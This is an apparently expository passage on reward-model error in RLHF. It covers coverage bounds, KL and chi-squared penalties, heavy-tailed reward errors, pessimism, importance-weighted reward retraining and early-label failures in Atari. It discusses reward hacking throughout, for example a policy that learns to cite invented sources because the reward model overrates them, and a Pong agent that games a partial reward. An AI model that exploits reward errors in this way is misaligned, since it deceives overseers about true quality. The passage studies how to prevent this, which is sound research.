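Developers never have the exact values or perfect reward models that the cleanest proofs assume, and an error too small to notice at the start of training can grow large later. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except those that cite an invented source, which it overrates by one point. π0 writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts. The mean squared error on π0's answers is then 0.001, and a test on 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of containing no overrated answer. If training makes answers with invented sources 200 times as likely, they make up one answer in five, and the policy's average score is 0.2 too high, even though the reward model has not changed. Training tends to cause this kind of shift because it makes highly scored answers more likely.

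### Coverage of answers and of steps

A coverage coefficient measures how well π0's answers represent those of the new policy, with higher numbers meaning worse coverage. For a single prompt, the average version is

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)],

which equals 1 when the two policies are the same. In the example, one answer in five is 200 times as likely as before and the rest are about 0.8 times as likely, so C(π) is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 40.6. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is 39.6 here.

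The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns coverage into a limit on error. If r̂ is the reward model's score and r* the true reward, then

E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ √(C(π) × E_π0[(r̂ − r*)²]).

In the example, the right-hand side is √(40.6 × 0.001) = 0.20, which equals the actual error. So no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about where the reward model is wrong.

For answers with several steps, Jia and colleagues compare two worst-case coefficients. Whole-answer coverage is the largest ratio π(τ)/π0(τ) over all rollouts τ. Per-step coverage is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of reaching a state and taking a particular step there. Per-step coverage is never larger than whole-answer coverage, because the probability of reaching a state and taking a step there is the sum of the probabilities of all rollouts that include that step.

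The probability ratio between the new policy and π0 can be much larger for a whole trajectory than for any single step, and this gap can grow exponentially with the trajectory's length. Imagine a 20-step task in which, at each step, a robot goes left or right around an obstacle and ends up in the same place either way. π0 chooses each side half the time, and the new policy goes left nine times in ten. No single step is more than 1.8 times as likely as before, but 20 lefts in a row are 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely.

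The lower figure depends on different histories leading to the same state, but in a language model the state before the last step records all the earlier choices. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, per-step coverage essentially reduces to whole-answer coverage. Small changes in token probabilities therefore compound, so if training raises the probability of every token in a 1,000-token answer by 1%, the answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

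### How many labels a given drift costs

Jia and colleagues' Theorem 1 relates coverage to the amount of data. Developers collect n rollouts from π0 and record only the total reward of each. They then choose step rewards r̂ from a class ℛ of candidate functions, by least squares, so that the sums match the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C_step(π) × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

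where J_r̂ is the expected total under the fitted rewards, H is the number of steps, C_step is per-step coverage and c is a constant. It is surprising that per-step coverage is enough when the labels describe whole rollouts, since errors on different steps might cancel in the total. The proof shows that they cannot do so everywhere. If the errors before or after a frequently visited state varied a lot, the totals of rollouts through that state would vary too, and the fit would be visibly poor.

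To keep the guaranteed error constant, n has to grow in proportion to coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Jia and colleagues also cite lower bounds showing that some problems require on the order of C_step/ε² labels for an error of ε, so these requirements are not just the result of a loose proof.

Sampling answers from the current policy requires far fewer labels, because the policy's coverage of itself is 1. In the invented-source example, about 200 of every 1,000 answers labeled from the new policy are of the overrated kind. Getting 200 such answers from π0 would take about 200,000 labels.

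Developers usually report drift as KL divergence, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The logarithm of C(π) is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is never smaller than the KL divergence (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). C(π) is therefore at least 148 when the KL divergence is 5 nats, and at least 22,000 when it is 10. In the worst case, the number of old labels needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

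Some of Theorem 1's assumptions are easy to meet, since developers can sample rollouts independently from π0 and a program that checks answers gives bounded rewards. The assumption that ℛ contains the true reward function is more doubtful when the reward represents human preferences, which vary between annotators. Comparisons also carry less information than scores. Jia and colleagues' version for preference labels multiplies the error bound by V × e^(2V), where V is the range of possible rewards. When two answers differ by five points, the preference model predicts that annotators choose the better one 99.3% of the time, so their choices provide little evidence of whether the gap is five points or eight.

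These are worst-case figures, and a trained reward model can do much better. A model that has learned to recognise valid proofs does not need a label for every proof. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) allows for this kind of generalisation by using a coverage coefficient restricted to the class of functions being fitted. The bounds are more useful for showing how quickly the need for labels can grow than for predicting how many labels a project will need.

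### Low error on old answers can hide a large loss

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the problem while keeping the same frozen reward model? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that in general it could not. They consider algorithms that may sample answers from π0, look up their probabilities and ask the reward model for scores, but never see a true reward. The reward model has mean squared error ε² on π0's answers. For every such algorithm, and any coverage C of 16 or more that π0 allows, there is a true reward function and a matching reward model for which the algorithm falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least

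¼ × √(C × ε²).

This shortfall in expected true reward is called regret. When C is 40 and ε² is 0.001, the regret is at least 0.05. The assumptions suit language models well, since π0 can be any policy and the rewards need only be bounded. The result shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Huang and colleagues add that mean squared error may be too crude a measure of reward-model quality, which would make their bounds conservative.

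They also studied best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that its results can get worse once N passes a threshold, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. π0 stays fixed in this method, so selecting among its answers is enough to expose the reward model's errors.

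### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what can be guaranteed if the measured reward, or proxy, merely correlates with the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation, above zero, over the states and steps that the reference policy visits. Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over π0 and G̃ its gain in the proxy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under π0. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

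G ≥ (1/ρ) × (G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

When both rewards are in standard units, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) to the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

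Suppose true quality in the invented-source example has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to the flaw. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.9945, which most developers would consider very good. Training raises the proxy by 0.66 standard deviations but leaves true quality unchanged. The theorem's correction is also 0.66, so the guaranteed gain is zero, which matches the actual gain in true quality.

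The theorem requires π0 to give some probability to everything the new policy does. Language models usually meet this condition because they give every token a positive probability, unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion under π0 can make χ² so large that the guarantee is useless. χ² is also hard to measure from samples, since a few rare answers can account for most of it. The assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards is more plausible. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and found that the two were correlated on the starting model's answers.

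Their results suggest penalising √χ² instead of KL divergence. In the language-model experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Across five runs, the best KL penalty gave 16.81 (standard deviation 0.27) and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94 (standard deviation 0.07). Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference between them is too small to tell which is better.

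For agents that act over many turns, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring χ² over the states the policy reaches, because a small change in one decision can lead an agent into states that π0 rarely reached. They prove that almost every penalty based only on step probabilities cannot guarantee the true reward in general. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two approaches are the same.

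### When a KL limit fails

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it increases only slightly when a rare answer becomes much more common. In the invented-source example, it is only 0.88 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the policy loses 0.09 to the penalty and gains 0.20 in measured reward, for a net gain of 0.11.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. It shows that for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average measured reward above the target. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than π0 in true quality as the KL divergence approaches zero.

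The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. Under π0, errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers gains at least 10 points on average, yet its KL divergence from π0 is only 0.02 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. Under the heavy tail, the χ² divergence is about a million, so a χ² limit can prevent a change that a KL limit allows. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limits on Rényi divergence keep the measured reward finite under a broad family of heavy tails.

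Kwa and colleagues assume that adding a token leads to a definite next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary chatbot training, but the heavy-tail condition is less certain to hold. A model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though they might behave that way over the range that matters.

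Kwa and colleagues tested this on open reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens did not clearly show whether the tail was light or heavy. The highest-scoring text they found in a separate search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so extreme errors may still exist.

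Kwa and colleagues' results for light tails are more encouraging. In that case, limiting KL divergence also limits the average measured reward. If error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed. But experiments with reward models have found that true quality falls after prolonged optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because the independence assumption fails.

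In their simple example, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go mostly to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. As the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers returns to where it started. A similar pattern could arise in a language model if annotators judge excellent and terrible answers reliably but are easily misled by the ones in between.

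Bounded rewards, such as a checker's 0 or 1 or Fu and colleagues' σ(r − r_ref), cannot have heavy tails. This prevents unlimited gains from error, but the gains can still be substantial. If errors lie within a range of one point, a KL divergence of k nats can raise their average by at most √(k/2), by Pinsker's inequality. At 2 nats this limit equals the full one-point range, so beyond that it provides no further constraint.

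### Pessimism about unsupported answers

Limits on distance from π0 also rely on the labelled data having come from π0, but developers often use preference data from other models. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed cases with three possible answers in which most of the data cover the best answer and a poor one hardly appears. If the rewards of these two answers differ by one point, the poor answer still has a 27% chance of winning a comparison. When it wins, DPO and several related methods give it too much probability. However large the dataset, these methods have at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that scores more than 0.15 below the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the starting model does not prevent this, because the reward estimate is unreliable where labels are scarce, and labels can be scarce even for answers the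 starting model is likely to give.

Pessimism tackles the uncertainty directly, by lowering the estimated reward where the data give little support. In the version that *Pointwise or Pairwise* analyses, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest

estimated reward − γ × √(C(π) − 1),

where γ reflects the reward model's estimation error and C(π) is measured against the labelled data. The regret is then at most 2γ√(C* − 1), where C* is the coverage of the best policy. Without the deduction, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might choose, since a frozen reward model could overrate any of them. Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at the same form of penalty, as C(π) − 1 is χ². The difficulty is that the algorithm has to know γ and the coverage of each policy it considers.

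Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), introduced by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replaces this calculation with a test of each token. The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its training texts. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less. During PPO training, the critic learns a value of −15, lower than any ordinary value, for text that ends in an unsupported token, and the usual value for all other text. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, but gets no extra penalty for moving towards supported answers that π0 rarely gave. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version keeps improving until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

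The BSPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and three smaller reward models, of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as proxies. In three runs of plain PPO, the proxy had to pick the better of two answers, one from the policy and one from the starting model. It was right 72 to 76% of the time when the policy's answer contained only supported tokens and 58 to 62% of the time when it did not, against 50% for guessing. BSPO kept the number of unsupported tokens low, and true reward kept rising at KL distances where it had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked about equally well, but values ten times above or below that range slowed improvement.

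In another experiment, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. After 158 training steps, the BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons. Plain PPO won 46.8%, down from 50.8% at step 79. A policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, another form of pessimism, won 51.8%.

Testing whether the labelled data supports each token cannot fully ensure that it covers the whole answer. Small shifts in probability compound, so a thousand supported tokens can still form an answer unlike anything in the data. The test also does not correct errors on familiar answers, where the proxy still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues also note that a new kind of prompt may have no supported answer. When the best answers lie outside the old data, pessimism steers the policy away from them, and developers need labels on such answers to find out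 how good they are.

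## Correcting old labels without collecting new ones

Labels on the current policy's answers would correct many of a reward model's errors, but they take time and money to collect. A cheaper option is importance weighting, which keeps the old labels and changes how much each one counts. When developers retrain the reward model, they give more weight to labelled answers of the kinds that π0 rarely wrote but the current policy often writes. In theory, this gives the right reward model for the current policy from π0's data alone. With language models, however, the exact weights are so uneven that developers have to weaken them until they have almost no effect, and the main experiment on the method doesn't show that the weakened weights help.

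### Reweighting a labelled pair

Suppose π0 wrote two answers to a prompt x, and an annotator preferred y to y′. The reward model's loss on this pair is

ℓ(y, y′) = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

which is small when the preferred answer has a clearly higher score. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that an annotator prefers y. If the current policy π had written the answers, the average loss would be the sum, over all pairs, of

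π(y) π(y′) × p(y ≻ y′) × ℓ(y, y′).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π0(y) π0(y′) leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into an average over π0's pairs, with each loss multiplied by

w(y, y′) = π(y)/π0(y) × π(y′)/π0(y′).

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this identity to retrain a reward model during policy training. The annotator's preference does not appear in the weight because it depends on the two texts and not on which model wrote them. Developers can compute both ratios from the models' probabilities, so they need no new answers or labels. But they do need to know which model wrote the labelled answers and to have its probabilities, which rules out much of the preference data they take from elsewhere.

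### Why a limited reward model needs the weights

If a reward model could represent the true reward exactly and had unlimited data, the weights would make no difference, because the true reward would be the best fit to both π0's pairs and the current policy's pairs. When a reward model cannot represent the true reward, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the best trade-off depends on which pairs are common.

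An invented example shows how far apart two compromises can be. Answers come in three lengths, and quality is highest at the middle one.

| Length | True quality | Share of π0's answers | Share of the current policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 300 words | 2 | 35% | 45% |
| 500 words | 1 | 5% | 50% |

The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per 100 words. Most of π0's informative pairs compare 100 words with 300, so the best fit to them adds 0.64 points per 100 words. It therefore scores a 500-word answer 1.3 points above a 300-word one, although the longer answer is one point worse. The best fit to the current policy's pairs subtracts 0.19 points per 100 words. Importance weighting recovers this fit from π0's pairs by giving a weight of 12.9 to each comparison of 300 with 500 words and 0.11 to each comparison of 100 with 300.

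Ackermann and colleagues call the unweighted estimate inconsistent. More labels on π0's answers bring it closer to 0.64, but the correct value for the current policy is −0.19. They prove that the weighted estimate converges to the best fit for the current policy and that, with N pairs and a largest weight of W, its excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to W/√N.

The corrected reward model is accurate only near the current policy. In the example, it now wrongly prefers 100 words to 300, and a policy trained on it for long enough would become too brief. Ackermann and colleagues therefore keep the policy in each new phase of training close to the one for which they fitted the reward model, and refit the reward model after each phase.

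Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task in which an action is a point in a square. The true reward has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units, too few to represent them. With a fixed reward model, PPO at first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When they refitted the reward model to the same original labels every 200,000 samples, using exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

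### How much data the weights leave

Uneven weights waste data. If 1,000 labelled answers have equal weights, they all contribute to the fit, but if one weight is far larger than the rest, the fit depends on a single answer. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of answers n when the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one weight dominates. For a large sample of single answers, the useful share n_eff/n approaches 1/C(π), where C(π) = E_π0[w²] is the coverage coefficient and w = π(y)/π0(y). In the invented-source example, C(π) was 40.6, so 1,000 of π0's answers are worth about 25 from the current policy.

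The share is easy to calculate if the log weights follow a normal distribution. Let their variance be s² under π0. Since the weights must average 1, the mean of the log weights is −s²/2. Under the current policy the mean is +s²/2, and this is the KL divergence by definition. The average squared weight is e^(s²), so

n_eff/n = exp(−2·KL).

At 5 nats of drift, the share is e^(−10), so 100,000 labelled answers are worth about 4 or 5. With pairs, both answers need a ratio, so the share falls to exp(−4·KL). At 5 nats that is about two in a billion, and a single pair would usually determine the fit.

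Such drift is hard to avoid in long answers. A whole answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the number of tokens, as Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO*. For a pair of the 1,000-token answers described earlier, each about 21,000 times as likely as before, the weight is about 440 million.

### Trading variance for bias

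Statisticians limit the damage by making the weights less extreme, which leaves the estimate somewhat biased towards π0. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the weights are exact, and with η = 0 every pair counts equally. Relative weighting replaces w by

w / (α + (1 − α)w),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, no pair can have a weight above 10.

Under the normal approximation, flattening raises the useful share of the data to exp(−2η²·KL). With a KL of 5 nats and η = 0.5, 100,000 labelled answers count as about 8,200 instead of 4 or 5. However, the reweighted answers then represent a policy whose divergence from π0 is η²·KL, here 1.25 nats, rather than the current policy, whose divergence is 5 nats.

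Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, measured this trade-off exactly in a toy language with four tokens and sequences of length six. The task was to estimate a new policy's improvement from old rollouts. The reward depended on the last token, and the average KL divergence was about 0.33. With no weights on the earlier tokens, the mean squared error was 0.296. Exact weights removed the bias but raised the error to 2.90 and cut the effective sample size to about a quarter. Raising the weights to the power 0.25, the best exponent tested, gave an error of 0.203 and kept 90% of the sample effective. A moderate exponent can therefore give a lower error than either extreme, at least for short sequences and small drift.

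### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting model, then run PPO for 100,000 samples with a KL penalty towards the starting model. They then compute a weight for each labelled pair and retrain the reward model on the same pairs, now weighted. The next stage uses the new reward model and a KL penalty towards the policy from the previous stage. It also starts with a fresh critic and optimiser state, because the old ones come from training on the previous reward.

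An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, replaced human annotators. It labelled 278,496 pairs and later measured how often each trained policy's answer beat a reference answer from the dataset. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The policies came from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

| Task and policy | Starting model | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
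|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

PPO and the three-stage method both used 300,000 samples in the summarisation runs, so longer training does not explain the difference. The figures for Pythia 1B summaries are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method. The other results come from single runs. The gains are large for summaries and only about three points for the chatbot task.

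Further tests support the method as a whole. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. In a single run with more stages, it reached 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Training took moderately longer, at 653 minutes for three stages on eight A100 processors compared with 549 for plain PPO. Each retraining of the reward model accounted for 52 minutes.

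Retraining more often did not help. Policies did better with 100,000 samples per stage than with shorter stages, and stages of 10,000 samples were much worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the critic is the cause, since it restarts from scratch at each stage and was still inaccurate for roughly its first 20,000 samples. A reward model that followed the policy more closely would therefore have a drawback, because the critic has to learn each new reward.

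### What produced the gain

In theory, the weights produce the improvement, but they were almost equal in the language-model experiments. Ackermann and colleagues set the flattening exponent to 0.001, which reduces a pair's exact weight of e^100 to e^0.1, or about 1.1. They also used relative weights with α = 0.9, which lowers the maximum to 10^0.001, or about 1.002.

Their charts include policies with KL divergences of tens of nats. For a policy 50 nats from π0, with flattening alone, the weights of labelled pairs have a standard deviation of only about 1.4% under the normal approximation. Reweighting then shifts the distribution of pairs by 0.0001 nats, when the full shift for both answers together would be 100. A reward model fitted with these weights is in effect fitted to π0's pairs.

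Ackermann and colleagues justify their exponent of 0.001 by suggesting that it roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. Their chatbot answers have 106 tokens, so that mean would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer, or 0.005 for a pair. They also tried larger exponents in two-stage runs on a variant of Pythia 1B. The win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. A thirtyfold change in the exponent made no consistent difference. Even at 0.03, the pairs would represent only 0.09 of the 100 nats, so these runs provide little evidence about what stronger weights would do.

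Another comparison separates the method's other changes. Its results come from single runs on Pythia 1B summaries, and the gold score is the judging model's average score.

| Training | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with a fresh critic and optimiser state | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a new KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
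| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

A reference reset, which moves the KL reference without changing the reward model, achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain. Some large training runs also use reference resets. The full method added 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. Its results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about two to three points, so one run of each kind is weak evidence for the 1.1-point difference and moderate evidence for the 4.2-point difference.

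Moving the reference also weakens the penalty on total drift, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether ordinary PPO with a weaker penalty would do as well. Lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the gold score, but no setting matched the full method. The main experiments kept PPO's coefficient at 0.05, so their comparison somewhat favours the new method.

To settle the question, they would need to retrain the reward model with uniform weights while keeping the new reference and the fresh critic, but they did not report such a run. Retraining could help even without the weights, because a new reward model makes slightly different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may lose some of that unearned reward. The remaining few points could come from this, from the weights or from chance. The toy task is good evidence that exact weights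 can work, but the language-model results mainly support training in stages with a moving reference.

### Other ways to reuse old labels

*WPO* (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO with Weighted Preference Optimization. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so the method weights each pair's contribution to the policy's own training. The weight depends on the current policy's probabilities for the two answers, adjusted for length. The method doesn't divide by the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers, so it suits data from other models, whose probabilities are often unavailable.

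Without the division, the weights do not correct for how common an answer already is in the data. Suppose the current policy gives two answers a probability of 25% each, but the old policy gave one 50% and the other 1%, so the first appears 50 times as often in the data. Weighting them by the exact ratios, 0.5 and 25, would make them count equally. Weighted Preference Optimization gives them the same weight, so the first still counts 50 times as much. Ackermann and colleagues show that the correction is exact only if the old policy gave every answer the same probability.

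In their experiments, Weighted Preference Optimization scored 47.0% on Pythia 1B summaries, compared with 43.7% for DPO. It did better than DPO in three of the six combinations of task and policy and worse in the other three, and both methods got worse with longer training. The advantage of the heuristic weights is therefore small and uncertain in this setting.

Another approach trains the reward model on some of the policy's new answers without asking anyone to label them. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, train a policy as usual, retrain the reward model with samples from it, then train a second policy from the original starting point. In one version, the policy writes ten answers to each instruction and a program groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, an answer from it becomes the preferred member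 of an artificial pair, and an answer from another group becomes the rejected one.

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the win rate on the AlpacaFarm instructions from 46.8% for PPO to 50.2% with simulated judges, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. The artificial labels rest on the assumption that the policy's most common answer is the best. This is reasonable for a factual question on which wrong answers differ from one another. It is much less safe when training has taught the policy a consistent fault, because the most common answer then contains the fault and is labeled as the best. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own implementation and found it worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, with results that varied widely between seeds (57.1% on average for Pythia 1B summaries, with a standard deviation of 9.7).

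Lang and colleagues' other version adds no labels. It treats two answers to the same instruction as two views of the same content, and trains the reward model to represent them similarly while still fitting the human preferences. This is a curious objective, because a reward model is meant to tell such answers apart. The win rate with simulated judges rose to 49.1%.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, do nearly the opposite with a method called MetaRM. They observed that, as PPO progressed, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt, and took this as a sign that it could no longer distinguish them. Each MetaRM update first makes a trial change to the reward model's parameters that spreads out its scores for the policy's new answers. It then computes the ordinary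 loss on old labelled pairs with the trial parameters, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters. To a first approximation, this favours ways of fitting the old labels that also separate the new answers.

Dou and colleagues alternated this retraining with PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and compared the result with the starting model on 100 prompts per task. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model on 39 after the first round, 62 after the second, 73 after the third and 67 after the fourth. For summaries, wins peaked at 78 in the fourth round and fell to 72 in the fifth. A drop of five or six wins on 100 prompts could be chance in any one task, but wins fell in all three tasks, with human judges as well as GPT-4. Retraining on the old labels seems to bring improvement for only a few rounds.

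In its best round, MetaRM also beat ordinary PPO on helpfulness, with 65 wins and 5 losses, though picking that round after seeing the results favours MetaRM somewhat. A bigger problem is that widely spread scores can still be in the wrong order, and we cannot use the old labels to check. Some of the narrowing in scores that Dou and colleagues observed may have been correct, because by their measure PPO made the policy's answers much more alike, and similar answers should have similar scores.

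Lang and colleagues pull the representations of two answers together, while Dou and colleagues push their scores apart, and both report better policies. As with importance weighting, it is unclear how much of the gain comes simply from retraining the reward model. Dou and colleagues do not compare their method with repeated rounds of PPO in which the reward model is retrained in the ordinary way.

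### Ratios for stale rollouts leave the reward as it was

PPO and GRPO already contain probability ratios, which might suggest that they correct an outdated reward automatically. Those ratios correct only for the age of the sample. If an older policy μ wrote the rollouts, the exact correction rests on the identity

E_μ[π(y)/μ(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y)] = E_π[r(y) × ∇ log π(y)].

The right-hand side is the update that fresh answers would give with the same reward r. If r overrates some answers, it overrates them on both sides. In the invented-source example, with a batch from π0, the ratio multiplies each overrated answer's contribution by 200. The algorithm then reinforces the fault as strongly as it would with fresh samples, because the ratio corrects for the change in policy but not for errors in r.

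Where the reward is sound, developers can reuse rollouts for a surprisingly long time. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, with rewards that do not depend on any earlier policy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard GRPO reached an average accuracy of 47.3% when it made four updates per batch of rollouts, and 41.8% when it made 1,024. Their modified version also made 1,024 updates per batch but reached 48.0%, and it cut training time from 23.7 to 18.1 hours. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models they tested.

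Tian and colleagues show that even a sample correction can be incomplete. GRPO gives each token its own ratio without accounting for how likely the current policy is to write the text before it. After many updates on the same batch, some tokens in low-scoring answers become extremely improbable. The current policy would almost never reach the text after them, but those later tokens can still have ordinary ratios and cause large updates. Training still collapsed when the researchers removed only the improbable tokens, but it remained stable when they removed the tokens that followed. Their final method discards any low-scoring answer that contains a token whose ratio is below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001.

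Ratios for whole answers account for the earlier text but have the same exponential variance that makes exact weights impractical for reward models. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the ratio W, for answers with a positive advantage, with W² × e^(3(1 − W)), which is 1 when W is 1 and only about 0.00015 when W is 5. With 64 updates per batch, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 61.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 48.6% when trained with GRPO. With four updates per batch, the averages were 70.0% and 54.0%, so reshaping the ratios reduced the harm from old samples but did not remove it. As in Tian and colleagues' study, a program checked the answers, and the rewards stayed correct throughout.

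Probability ratios can update the reward itself when the label is an average over completions. In the rectangle problem, π0 finished correctly 20% of the time after writing the equation, and the improved policy does so 90% of the time. If developers kept π0's endings, they can weight each one by its probability under the improved policy divided by its probability under π0. Correct endings then have an average weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and wrong ones 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the weighted success rate is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.90, which matches the improved policy's rate. Developers need the text of each ending to compute its weight, so stored success counts are not enough. The estimate is also noisy. Eight weighted endings give at most about as much information as two new ones from the improved policy, and 17% of the time none of the eight is correct, which makes the estimate 0.

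## Games and simulated robots, where the true score is known

Reweighting doesn't help when the old data contain almost none of the current policy's behaviour. Researchers can instead collect new labels during training, and they first tested how much this matters in video games and simulated robots. These tasks have a programmed score, which researchers can hide from the agent while training it on a learned reward, and then use to check whether the agent improved. A program can also replace human annotators by choosing whichever of two clips scored higher.

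### Labels from the start of training only

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that developers later adapted to language models. Annotators compare one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour while the agent and the reward model are still training, so later clips show more skilled behaviour. The first clips come from an untrained agent. Comparisons of these clips made up a quarter of the labels for the simulated robots and 500 of the 5,500 labels for each Atari game.

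Christiano and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by running a version that collected all its labels at the start. Both versions used about the same number of simulated labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. They published the scores as learning curves, averaged over five runs for robots and three for games, and singled out the early-label version for its poor performance. Since the number of labels hardly changed, the likely cause is the kind of behaviour the labels covered.

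In Pong, a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball. Agents trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player misses most balls, so the agent probably lost many points and won very few in the early clips. A reward model can learn from such clips that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. In general, Christiano and colleagues explain, the agent's behaviour changed during training, and the early labels captured only part of the true reward.

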